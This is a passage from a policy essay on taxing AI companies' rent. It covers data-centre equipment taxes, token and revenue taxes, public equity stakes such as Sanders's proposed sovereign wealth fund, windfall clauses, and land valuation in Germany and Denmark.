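Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, reports that Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion of tax revenue from data centres this year. This probably includes the tax on their land and buildings. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) puts their share of the county's tax revenue at almost 40%, while the civic group Loudoun Coalition, in *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), puts it at 45% of local taxes. Data centres occupy less than 3%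 of the county's land, according to Rizer (2025), who promotes economic development there.

A moderate equipment tax evidently does not always drive data centres away. Neighbouring Prince William County (2025) reports that it raised its rate on computer equipment from $2.15 to $3.70 in 2024 and then decided on $4.15, while data centres continued to invest. It has since approved $4.50, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. These increases came during a construction boom, so they are poor evidence of what companies would do in a weaker market.

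Some of the tax may fall on landowners. If Loudoun taxes equipment more heavily than other places do, developers will pay less for land there, up to the point where the county's cables and connections no longer make up for the extra tax. A tax on movable equipment can therefore collect some of the land's rent indirectly. A land value tax would collect it directly, without penalising owners for installing newer chips.

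The revenue also shrinks as equipment ages. On the schedule above, the tax on a chip falls by four fifths between its first year and its fifth. To replace that revenue, Loudoun has needed to keep approving data centres that many residents oppose. Marketplace reports that the county has set up a stabilisation fund, which will get most of its money from data centre taxes.

### Why none of these taxes targets rent

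Two companies with the same sales can earn very different amounts of rent. Suppose two AI developers each have revenue of $10 billion and own $8 billion of chips. The first needs all $10 billion to cover its costs and a normal return for its investors. The second needs only $6 billion, so it earns $4 billion of rent.

| Tax | Developer with no rent | Developer with $4 billion of rent |
|---|---|---|
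| 3% of revenue | $300 million | $300 million |
| 5% of the value of chips | $400 million | $400 million |
| 50% of rent | Nothing | $2 billion |

The first two taxes push the first developer below a normal return, so it has to raise prices, cut costs or eventually leave the market. The second developer is better able to pay, but neither tax takes more than a tenth of its rent.

Based on Anthropic's accounts, a 3% tax on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost it $510 million. If it could not have raised its prices, the tax would have nearly doubled its operating loss.

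A land tax avoids this problem because a site's value depends on the rent it can earn, whereas the cost of a chip is mainly its purchase price. Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on chip makers as a separate question, because a maker may earn monopoly rent that a government can tax efficiently. But the tax would have to apply to the maker's profit above a normal return, since a charge on each chip sold would be another tax on compute.

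### Why business use matters

Korinek and Lockwood sort AI taxes by the part of the economy they affect.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Their advice while people are still the main consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Reproducible capital | Use only if consumption taxes cannot do the job |
| Robot tax | Reproducible capital | Use only if consumption taxes cannot do the job |
| Token tax | Consumption, if business use is exempt | Collect like a sales tax or value added tax |
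| Tax on digital or robot services | Consumption, if business use is exempt | Collect like a sales tax or value added tax |

A tax on reproducible capital discourages companies from making more of it, while a tax on what people consume does not favour one way of producing it over another.

The advice rests on the production efficiency result, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. If a government can tax final goods freely and can tax away pure profits, it should not tax what businesses buy from each other. It can raise the money it needs by taxing final goods, without pushing companies towards more expensive production methods.

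For example, a translation company can produce a document with AI for $10 or with older software for $10.50. A 10% tax on AI raises the cost of using it to $11, so the company switches to the older software. Producing the document now takes 50 cents more in resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxes the finished translation at 10% instead, the company keeps using AI and the government collects $1.

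Taxing business use also taxes some products twice. Suppose a company buys $100 of access to a model, adds $50 of its own work and sells an app to consumers. With a 10% tax on every sale, it pays $110 for the model and has to charge $160 before tax, or $176 with tax. A rival that owns both the model and the app pays tax only on the final sale, so it can charge $165. The tax therefore favours large companies that do everything themselves. Casar's bill counts some deals between affiliates, which may reduce this advantage. A value added tax removes the advantage, because each business gets back the tax it paid on its purchases.

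Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. The comparison is fair for a tax meant to raise money, but the 1971 result assumes that governments have good alternatives. If consumers can easily evade sales taxes, or if governments cannot compensate displaced workers cheaply, some tax on business use may be worth the waste it causes.

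Casar's bill departs from production efficiency by design. Casar argues that companies now get a tax break when they automate a job, and he wants the new tax to help cancel that break. Exempting business use would defeat this purpose, because businesses are the ones replacing workers with AI.

### A fixed charge or a percentage

A government could charge a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. The choice matters because token prices fall quickly. If they fell by 92% again, as they did after GPT-4, a million tokens that cost $10 today would cost 80 cents within two years.

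| Price of a million tokens | Fixed charge of $1, as a share of the price | Tax at 10% of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 10% | $1.00 |
| $3.00 | 33% | $0.30 |
| $0.80 | 125% | $0.08 |

A fixed charge that seemed modest when parliament passed it would more than double the price two years later. It would also fall hardest on cheap models, which may be the only ones a school or a small business can afford. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so two companies could owe different amounts for the same sentence.

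A percentage tax avoids the growing burden, but it raises less from each token as the price falls. If the price fell from $10 to 80 cents, customers would have to use 12.5 times as many tokens for the government to collect the same revenue.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on calculations partly because they think its revenue would be more stable. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, revenue from a tax on calculations falls by half, while revenue from a fixed charge per token stays the same. However, they propose a percentage tax, and its revenue would also fall if the developer passed its savings on to customers.

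### How much customers pay

Suppose AI companies charge $10 for a million tokens and the government adds a tax of $1. With a supply elasticity of 4 and a demand elasticity of 1, the incidence rule (supply elasticity divided by the sum of the two) gives a buyer's share of

4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

Customers pay $10.80 and sellers keep $9.80. Supply matches demand at these prices because paying 8% more makes customers buy 8% less, and receiving 2% less makes sellers supply 8% less.

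The elasticities are only an example, but supply should respond strongly over several years because companies can buy more chips. Supply responds much less during a shortage, when more chips are not available. If the supply elasticity were 0.25, customers would bear only 20% of the tax. Much of the rest would come out of chip owners' scarcity margin, because AI companies would bid less for computing time. A token tax can therefore collect some rent for a year or two, but after that customers would pay most of it.

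When the customer is a business, it will try to pass the tax on again. Gordon and Patel note that a token tax falls on both productive and wasteful uses, and that its costs can spread through the economy wherever companies use AI to make other things. People who have never used a chatbot could pay the tax through higher prices for insurance or groceries.

#### What Amazon did

No country has taxed tokens long enough for anyone to measure who pays. The nearest comparison is a digital services tax, which applies to the gross revenue that large digital companies earn from a country's users. Muddasani and Langenmayr (2025) studied how Amazon responded to such taxes. When France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, Amazon announced a 3% increase in the fees it charges independent sellers there. When Britain introduced a 2% tax the next year, Amazon raised its British fees by 2%.

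The matching percentages suggest that Amazon passed almost all of the tax on to sellers, but they do not show how much shoppers paid. On a €100 item with a €15 fee, a 3% fee increase costs the seller 45 cents. The seller might raise the price by that amount or accept a smaller profit, and a price change of less than half a per cent is hard to detect among ordinary price movements. Amazon also had a political reason to blame the government for the increase, and it might have raised some fees anyway.

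#### When a revenue tax can reach rent

Wei Cui and Nigar Hashimzade defend digital services taxes in *The Digital Services Tax as a Tax on Location-Specific Rent* (2019). They argue that a digital platform earns income from a country's users that it could not earn elsewhere, and that serving those users costs it very little. A tax on this income resembles the royalty a mining company pays for a country's minerals. The mining company cannot move the ore, and the platform will not give up the country's users to avoid a small tax.

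Their argument depends on low running costs and market power. Suppose 20 million people would take an AI subscription if it were free, and each dollar added to the monthly price reduces that number by one million. The table shows how a 3% revenue tax changes the seller's most profitable price, or the competitive price.

| Seller | Price before tax | Price after tax | Tax per subscriber | Customers' share |
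|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly with no running costs | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0.30 | None |
| Monopoly with running costs of $4 | $12.00 | $12.06 | $0.36 | 17% |
| Competing companies with running costs of $4 | $4.00 | $4.12 | $0.12 | All |

The first seller is the kind Cui and Hashimzade have in mind. It already charges the price that brings in the most revenue, and that price still brings in the most after the government takes 3%. Amazon's fee increases don't fit this theory well, perhaps because running a marketplace and its warehouses costs a lot.

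AI companies are also a poor fit for a revenue tax for now, because every answer uses expensive computing time and competition has often kept prices near running costs. If one company came to dominate the market and the cost of an answer fell close to zero, a revenue tax would collect more of its rent. But the company still couldn't deduct the cost of training the model, which it could do under a cash-flow tax.

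### The best case for these taxes

Revenue and equipment taxes bring in money before AI companies become profitable. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, and Gordon and Patel warn that substantial revenue from a windfall tax may be years away. Loudoun collects its equipment tax from companies whether or not they report a profit. Faivre and Cen add in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies already know how to file tax returns and governments know how to audit them, whereas many other ways of regulating AI need new institutions.

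A small tax would not necessarily do much damage either. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, said the search company was willing to pay a 10% token tax. One company's willingness is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, but a tax of 2% or 3% is small compared with the price cuts that AI customers have become used to.

#### Reaching foreign sellers

Most countries have no leading AI company, and foreign developers can book their profits elsewhere. A token tax lets a country collect money from its residents' use of AI. Irwin and colleagues see this as a way to share the gains with poorer countries, but they note that the United States has threatened to retaliate against digital services taxes.

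However, collecting money from a foreign company does not mean that foreigners bear the tax. A small country buys a tiny share of the world's AI services, so competing sellers can easily serve customers elsewhere if its tax makes sales there less profitable. Supply to that country is therefore extremely elastic, so its residents pay nearly all of the tax. The tax falls on foreign rent only if the seller has market power, as Cui and Hashimzade assume. Even without that power, the tax can be worth having because, like any other sales tax, it raises money, and because foreign sellers should not escape a tax that domestic ones pay.

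#### Slowing displacement and harm

The existing tax system favours machines in some decisions, because employers and workers pay payroll taxes on wages and no such tax applies to software. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates supports taxing AI tokens and robots because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Albrecht quotes the economist Simon Johnson, who calls a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation".

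A low tax would save jobs only where AI is barely cheaper than a person. If AI can do a $60,000 job for $5,000, a 3% tax adds $150 and the employer still chooses AI. If AI would cost $59,000, the tax adds $1,770 and the employer keeps the worker. The economy would lose little in that case, because AI would have saved only $1,000. This is the best argument for a small tax on business use, though cutting payroll taxes would address the same problem without making AI more expensive.

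Korinek and Lockwood cite a 2025 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz that supports steering inventors towards technology that helps workers, when compensating the losers is costly. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering stops being useful once AI has made most labour nearly worthless. The case for steering is therefore strongest early in the transition.

Taxes can discourage other harms. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on data centres' electricity could encourage more efficient models, while a charge on the capacity they reserve could encourage steadier demand. A tax has to target the harm it is meant to reduce. A token tax would do little for a town with a strained water supply, because a company could pay it and keep using just as much water. Faivre and Cen think taxes may be poorly suited to some harms, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy.

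#### Revenue or restraint

Gordon and Patel object that raising money and curbing AI use are conflicting goals. The more a tax reduces AI use, the less there is left to tax.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI services and sellers pass on the whole tax. Each 1% added to the price reduces use by 0.2% of its original level in the first row below, and by 3% in the second.

| Customers' response | With a 10% tax | With a 30% tax |
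|---|---|---|
| Weak | Use falls 2%, revenue is $9.8 billion | Use falls 6%, revenue is $28.2 billion |
| Strong | Use falls 30%, revenue is $7 billion | Use falls 90%, revenue is $3 billion |

If customers respond weakly, the higher tax raises plenty of money but hardly slows automation. If they respond strongly, tripling the rate cuts revenue by more than half. A government that mainly wants to prevent harm can accept the lost revenue but should not promise to spend that money.

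Casar's bill sharpens this conflict by raising the rates when unemployment rises. If AI caused the unemployment, the higher rates would bring in more money for displaced workers, provided companies did not cut their use of AI too much. But the rates would rise whatever caused the unemployment. In a recession that began with a banking crisis, AI companies would pay higher rates just as their customers were cutting back.

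Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, says in the announcement from Casar's office that the tax would raise little if AI does not replace millions of jobs. That is doubtful, because the lowest rates apply even when unemployment is low. At those rates, Anthropic alone would owe about $2 billion a year on its recent sales, even if none of its customers replaced employees with its models.

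## Taking a public share of AI companies and paying out the proceeds

A tax on revenue raises the cost of every sale, so customers pay much of it. A government that owns shares in an AI company receives part of the profit after all costs. Like a tax on monopoly profit, this share ownership does not change the company's most profitable price. Whether the government collects any rent depends on how it got the shares.

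### Buying shares and taking them

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year forever. Of this, $4 billion is a normal 10% return on the $40 billion invested in the company, and $6 billion is rent. Buyers who want a 10% return will pay $100 billion for the company. A government that buys a tenth of the shares pays $10 billion and receives $1 billion a year, which it could have earned on any equally risky investment. It gains none of the rent, because the price it paid the sellers already included the value of the future rent.

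A government that pays the market price comes out ahead only if the company does better than buyers expected, as Intel did. The US government acquired 9.9% of the chip maker for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports that the stake was worth more than $50 billion by the following May. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that chip shares generally rose strongly over the period. A similar purchase before a slump would have lost money.

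If the government takes the tenth by law without paying for it, it gets the same $1 billion a year. The people who own the company on the day of the announcement bear the loss, as landowners do with an unexpected land tax. They lose more than a tenth of the rent, because $400 million of what the government receives each year is the normal return on money they invested. Taking the stake does no economic damage if it comes as a surprise and nobody expects it to happen again.

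Investors who do expect it may decide not to invest. In the earlier example, five AI developers each invest 10 billion for a one-in-five chance of 60 billion, and each needs expected receipts of at least 11 billion. If the government announces beforehand that it will take half the shares of any winner, each developer can expect only 6 billion, and nobody invests. The most the government could take without deterring them is one twelfth, or 8.3%, which is worth 5 billion, the full amount of true rent. It could take far more if it also paid the same fraction of all five developers' costs, but that would be equivalent to a cash-flow tax.

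### Altman's annual charge on companies and land

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a recurring version in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares into an American Equity Fund, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. The fund would distribute both to all adults. Altman put the value of American companies at about $50 trillion and of private land at about $30 trillion, so the two taxes would raise $1.25 trillion and $750 billion a year. That is about $7,700 a year for each of 260 million adults. He expected asset values to grow and estimated the payment could reach $13,500 within a decade.

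The first-year figure is too high because the charges would lower the values they apply to. With interest at 5%, the price formula implies that a 2.5% tax lowers the price of land by a third, so the land charge would raise about $500 billion.

The land charge takes a third of the rent and leaves the amount of land unchanged, whereas the company charge applies to every large company whether or not it earns any rent. A shareholder who needs 8% a year, and loses 2.5% of her stake each year to new shares, will want the company to earn about 10.5%, so projects that would have earned 9% no longer go ahead. If the fund kept all the shares it received, it would own more than half of every large American company after 28 years.

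### A single payment in shares

In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a tax that would give the public a stake in each AI company. Each company would pay it only once, to avoid gradual nationalisation. They want the public to have a say in how companies run AI as well as a share of the profit. They do not set a rate, but they intend the stake to fall short of control.

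Companies could pay in one of three ways:

- They could issue shares in the same proportions as the classes they already have. This is simple, but the public would get more votes in some companies than in others, and would own part of any unrelated business.
- They could move their AI into a separate company and hand over part of that. The public would own only AI, but the parent company could shift profit out of the new one, and no other outside shareholders would be there to object.
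- They could issue a new kind of share whose terms the law sets, such as board seats or a right to profits.

Small companies could be exempt. Chip makers could owe the tax too if they earned enough of their revenue from AI companies.

A company can pay a tax in shares before it has any profit or cash, which is an advantage over a profit tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that the tax would discourage some investment, though they think AI is lucrative enough to withstand it. They call any estimate of the effect speculative. The five-developer example suggests that a stake of a few per cent could be harmless where a large one would stop investment altogether. Leaving the rate to politics therefore doesn't answer the main economic question, which is how large the stake can be without deterring too much investment.

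### Sanders's 50% stake

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would require any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI to issue enough new shares to give the government half of all its shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, and each existing owner's stake would halve.

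The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers AI data centres, the computing equipment in them, advanced robotics, and any model trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI within 90 days. According to the Act's summary, companies could not escape it by moving offshore if Americans still managed them or most of their shareholders stayed the same.

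A commission of seven, with no more than four members from one party, would vote the government's shares and appoint as many directors as the shares allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicted with the other shareholders' financial interests. The commission would publish its votes at least quarterly. With half the votes, it could block most decisions but could not pass one that every other shareholder opposed.

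The $200 million threshold is so abrupt that a company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its equity. Founders who expected to exceed the threshold would have good reason to stay below it or sell the company.

The Act would also tax every later issue of shares, which is worse for investment than the initial payment. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax, and the government owns half. The company wants to sell $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that will be worth exactly $10 billion. It has to give the government as many shares as it sells. The company ends up worth $110 billion, of which the government owns $55 billion, the new investors $10 billion, and the original private owners $45 billion. The original owners have lost $5 billion on a project that earned a normal return. They would agree to the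 project only if the data centre were worth at least $20 billion.

A company could avoid this cost by borrowing the money or using its own profits. This would be much easier for Nvidia or Google than for a start-up, which has little profit and would struggle to borrow billions.

#### Where the cash would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the fund's size from current share prices. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, or $350 billion, on direct payments, health care, education and housing. The fund couldn't be required to sell shares to make these payments, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Nvidia, the most profitable of the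 likely targets, earns about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate.

Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay roughly a tenth of the 5% dividend that Sanders promises. Companies that had to pay more would invest less. If the public fund sold shares to raise cash instead, it would gradually give up its votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that a fund could borrow against its shares, but it would have to repay the loans out of the same dividends. The fund could more easily raise cash and keep its votes if AI companies matured and began to pay out most of their profit, though that could take many years.

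Share prices would probably also fall by more than the dilution, because private shareholders would own half of a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. Sanders has said he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. His office says the companies would bear the losses if they lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the annual payments would shrink with the fund.

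A government that only wants rent could take non-voting shares that pay the same dividends as voting shares. Voting shares make sense if it also wants to influence what AI companies do, but it should weigh them against ordinary regulation, which does not require owning the company.

### What the companies have offered

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic has also suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that people in the industry expected companies to donate between 1% and 5% of their shares. Altman met Sanders in June and told him that he wanted the public to own shares but could not support a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026).

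The companies are worth a combined $14 trillion at the valuations behind Sanders's estimate. If all of them gave the fund 5%, it would hold $700 billion, and paying out 4% of that each year would give each adult about $108.

Companies may want something in return for giving the public shares. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) warns that a fund could end up protecting AI companies from regulation and competition. If the government tolerated a monopoly in return for a 5% stake, customers could easily lose more through higher prices than the public gained in dividends.

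#### The White House talks

President Trump said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any government shares in AI companies into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund.

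In early July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks about a public ownership deal. A week later, Altman said such reports contained many inaccuracies, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). According to Axios, a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the law that allowed the Intel purchase does not cover AI developers. Trump was still noncommittal about a national stake in October, when he told TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Cameron reports.

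#### Windfall clauses

A company could also promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues called this a windfall clause in a 2020 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They measured profits as a share of world output, so that the company would pay nothing unless AI transformed the economy. The table shows their illustrative rates, assuming world output of $120 trillion.

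| Annual profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia would already be in the second band and owe about $1.4 billion a year. A company that earned $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion.

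The windfall clause hardly discourages investment, because investors give little weight to profits on that scale when they decide whether to fund a company. For the same reason, companies give up little by signing it, and they would owe large sums only once they were rich and powerful enough to resist paying. OpenAI has already dropped a similar commitment. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the caps and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead. A windfall clause is worth having only if it is a contract that outsiders can enforce, and even then it would not cover any company that refused to sign.

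### Alaska and Norway owned the oil first

Sanders compares his fund with those of Alaska and Norway. Both have turned natural resources into lasting public wealth.

| Fund | Value | Value per resident | What it owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Over $2 trillion | Over $390,000 | Shares in thousands of companies around the world, bonds and property |
| Alaska | Over $89 billion | About $120,000 | A broad mix of investments |
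| Sanders's proposal | $7 trillion (estimate) | About $20,000 | American AI companies |

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that Norway and Alaska used revenue from resources they already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Norway claimed the seabed in 1963, six years before companies made the first big discovery there. It also taxes oil profits heavily, but it shares the cost of exploration. Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, its largest oilfield, and sold leases to companies that knew they would owe royalties. In both places companies could take the state's claim into account before they spent money, whereas AI companies had already built their models when Sanders proposed to take half.

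The Act's answer is that AI is itself a public resource, because developers trained it on work the public created. This argument has some force as a matter of fairness, but it doesn't reassure future investors, and it doesn't support 50% over any other share, because nobody can measure the public's contribution.

The United States owns some things that AI companies need and have not yet used, such as federal land suitable for data centres, radio spectrum and unique public records. It could lease these on terms that companies knew in advance and put the money in a fund. This would be much closer to Alaska's oil fund, although it would raise far less than $7 trillion.

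### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

If the fund reached $7 trillion and paid out 1% a year, it would distribute $70 billion. Shared among 260 million adults, that is

$70 billion / 260 million = about $270 each

A 4% payout would give each adult about $1,080, and Sanders's 5% about $1,350. His office's figure of just over $1,000 is lower because it includes children. Even 1% is more than technology companies typically pay in dividends. A fund can pay 4% for ever only if its investments earn at least 4% above inflation, and Norway's government assumes a return of about 3%.

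People who already own shares in the taxed companies would receive the payment but also bear part of the tax. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up roughly a third of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Someone with $60,000 of retirement savings in shares, a third of it in companies that owed the tax on their whole business, would lose about $10,000 at the start, equal to about nine years of payments at $1,080. Most people own much less than this and the richest own far more, so the fund would still redistribute a great deal.

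Alaska also shows that the size of a fund does not determine how much residents receive. Each year, the state's politicians decide how much of the money goes to residents and how much pays for schools and other services. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, though the fund did not lose two thirds of its value in those years.

### Dividends, services or lower taxes on work

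The best use of the money depends on what AI does to jobs. With $280 billion a year, the government could pay every adult $1,080 a year. If wages totalled $14 trillion, it could instead cut the tax rate on wages by two percentage points.

| Annual earnings | Gain from an equal dividend | Gain from the tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,080 | Nothing |
| $50,000 | $1,080 | $1,000 |
| $200,000 | $1,080 | $4,000 |

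The tax cut does more for the economy, because people keep more of each extra dollar they earn. Most of the growth in the American land tax simulation came from cutting other taxes in this way. The tax cut also makes workers slightly cheaper compared with machines. But it doesn't help people who have lost their jobs, and it loses its purpose if AI eventually leaves few people in work. An equal dividend reaches everyone, so the government doesn't have to determine who lost a job because of AI.

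Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, despite the common worry that a dividend would make recipients stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of states whose job markets had looked similar before it paid its first dividend in 1982. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. They thought that some people had cut their hours and that spending from the dividend had created jobs for others.

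This is good evidence that $1,000 or $2,000 a year does not cause people to leave work in large numbers, but weak evidence about a payment large enough to live on. The spending effect might also be smaller for a national dividend. Alaska's dividend comes largely from investments outside the state, while a fund holding shares in American AI companies would pay Americans with money that other Americans would otherwise have received.

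Public services are better than cash where needs vary widely. A $1,080 cheque covers little of a $50,000 hospital bill, and it is more than a healthy person needs for health care. At $15,000 a place, the same $280 billion would pay for nearly 19 million childcare places, about as many as there are American children under five. But services need steady funding, because a government cannot close a fifth of its nurseries whenever share prices fall. A dividend can vary from year to year, as Alaska's does.

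A mixed approach would therefore make sense. While most adults still work, the government could use the dependable part of the income to cut payroll taxes or fund services, and pay out the rest as equal dividends. It could shift towards larger dividends if wages fell as a share of national income.

### When the whole fund is one industry

Norway invests its oil and gas revenue in small stakes across almost every other industry. Sanders's fund would instead keep its shares in a single industry, AI. The table shows what would happen if AI shares fell by 60% and other investments kept their value.

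| | Fund holds only AI shares | Fund holds a quarter in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the fall | $7 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Value after the fall | $2.8 trillion | $5.95 trillion |
| Payment to each adult at 4% | $430 | $915 |

The fund could make payments fall more gradually by basing them on its average value over five years, rather than over one year as the Act does.

One argument for accepting this risk is that AI shares, unlike shares in supermarkets and banks, would work like insurance against losing a job to AI. If AI replaces many workers and makes its owners rich, the fund pays the most just when people need it. If AI disappoints, the fund shrinks but people still have their wages.

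The insurance would fail if cheap open-weight models replaced millions of workers while competition kept AI companies' profits near zero. The gains would go to customers, and displaced workers would own half of an industry that earned almost nothing. A fund that also held shares in the companies that use AI would be better protected, as would a government that could still tax consumption.

Public ownership could also weaken the competition that keeps AI cheap. The fund would own half of every large competitor, so it would lose money when they undercut each other. The Act forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban if directors at every company had the same instructions.

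The government would face a similar temptation as a regulator. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* notes that part-ownership could complicate regulation and make a bailout more likely. The Act bars using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could use other money. Suppose a new competition rule cut the value of AI companies by a fifth. Customers would gain from lower prices, but a $7 trillion fund would lose $1.4 trillion, and at a 4% payout every adult's annual cheque would fall by about $215. Voters would notice the smaller cheque more easily than the lower prices.

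## Valuing the tax base and stopping avoidance

Unlike shares in a listed company, most assets that earn rent have no public price, so a government that taxes them has to estimate their value. It also has to stop owners from moving the assets or their income where it cannot tax them. Land cannot move, but valuing it has caused serious trouble even in countries with long experience of land value taxation.

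### How assessors separate land from buildings

A property's price is the value of its land plus the value of its building, so an assessor who knows the price and one of these values can work out the other. Suppose a house sells for 500,000 and would cost 300,000 to rebuild. If the assessor takes off a third for age, the building is worth 200,000 and the land 300,000.

Subtraction works badly when land is a small part of the total. If the assessor overvalues this building by 10%, the land value comes out 7% too low. If the building were worth 400,000 of the 500,000, the same mistake would make the land value 40% too low. Data centres are an extreme case. At the costs given earlier, the servers and buildings on a 100 MW site cost about $4.4 billion, so a 4% error in valuing them would be as large as the value of the site's early grid connection.

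Many assessors therefore try to value land directly. Doucet's *Does Georgism Work, Part 3* describes how they start with sales of vacant plots and of buildings bought for demolition. A computer can then estimate the value of other plots by taking a weighted average of nearby sale prices, with the nearest counting most. City centres often have too few such sales, so a second method also uses sales of ordinary buildings. Two houses next door to each other have almost the same location, so the difference in their prices mostly reflects the buildings. A computer can use such differences to estimate what the buildings are worth, then subtract that from the sale prices to get the value of the land.

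Kolbe and colleagues tested both methods in Berlin, which keeps unusually good sales records. The first method's estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with the land values set by local experts, and it could not produce estimates for the centre. The second method's estimates had a correlation of 0.85, which Doucet takes to mean a margin of error of about 15%. But a correlation measures whether two sets of values rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. It would be perfect even if every estimate were double the experts' figure. The experts might also be wrong, so comparing the estimates with later sale prices would be a better test.

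Cost is less of an obstacle. British Columbia, which has 5 million people, revalues every property each year with about 690 staff. Doucet cites an estimate that computer valuation costs €20 a property, about 1% of a typical tax bill of €2,000.

### Baden-Württemberg's zone values

The German state of Baden-Württemberg has taxed land but not the buildings on it since January 2025. Local committees of experts set a value per square metre for each zone, and the tax office multiplies it by the area of the plot. The office does not adjust for traffic noise or the risk of flooding. The tax rate is 30% lower for homes than for other property. The state will update the land values every seven years.

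Germany's highest tax court upheld the law in May 2026, in two cases that show how rough the method is. According to the Bundesfinanzhof's *Landesgrundsteuergesetz Baden-Württemberg ist nicht verfassungswidrig* (2026), one owner had a long, narrow plot in Karlsruhe with a garden at the back. The local experts had valued the first 40 metres of a plot's depth at €510 per square metre and garden land beyond that at a third of that rate. The owner declared €430,000 on this basis, but the tax office applied €510 to the whole plot and arrived at €565,000. In the other case, a couple in Stuttgart wanted 7% off a valuation of €607,000 because of traffic noise.

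Both lost. An owner can get a lower value only by paying for a professional appraisal that comes out more than 30% below the official value. The Karlsruhe owner produced one that was 36% lower, but too late for the court to consider it. The court knew of no method that would be more accurate and still manageable for so many plots. It also accepted a version of George's argument, that public services are reflected mostly in land values, while a building's value depends mainly on what its owner has invested.

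The method is unfair to some owners, but it keeps the tax neutral because it ignores how they use their land. Its errors are tolerable because the tax is low. At Stuttgart's 2025 rates, the couple would owe about €880 a year, or 0.15% of the official value. If their land were worth 30% less than that value, they would overpay by about €265. Under a 5% land tax, they would overpay by about €9,100, and a court might be less willing to accept the error.

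### Denmark's troubled revaluation

Denmark wanted more precise valuations, so its new system uses a statistical model to value each property individually. In September 2026 the tax authorities admitted that an error in the model had affected about 100,000 flats, a third of Denmark's owner-occupied flats. Elmelund (2026) reports in *100.000 ejendomsvurderinger lavet forkert* that about 20,000 of those valuations were wrong by more than 20%. A separate error affected about 30,000 single-storey shops and offices. Hvidtfeldt-Bøjlesen (2026) reports in *Skat retter fejl* that land values for this type of property will rise by more than 70% as the authorities correct the error.

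The work is also years late. Thousands of homeowners will probably not receive their final 2022 valuations before the end of 2026, according to Ambrosius's *Ny forsinkelse truer tusindvis af boligejere* (2026). In June the government proposed replacing the 2026 and 2027 valuations with the 2022 and 2023 figures, raised in line with local prices, and sharply restricting appeals until 2029 (B.T., *Lov om ejendomsvurderinger hastebehandles inden ferien*, 2026).

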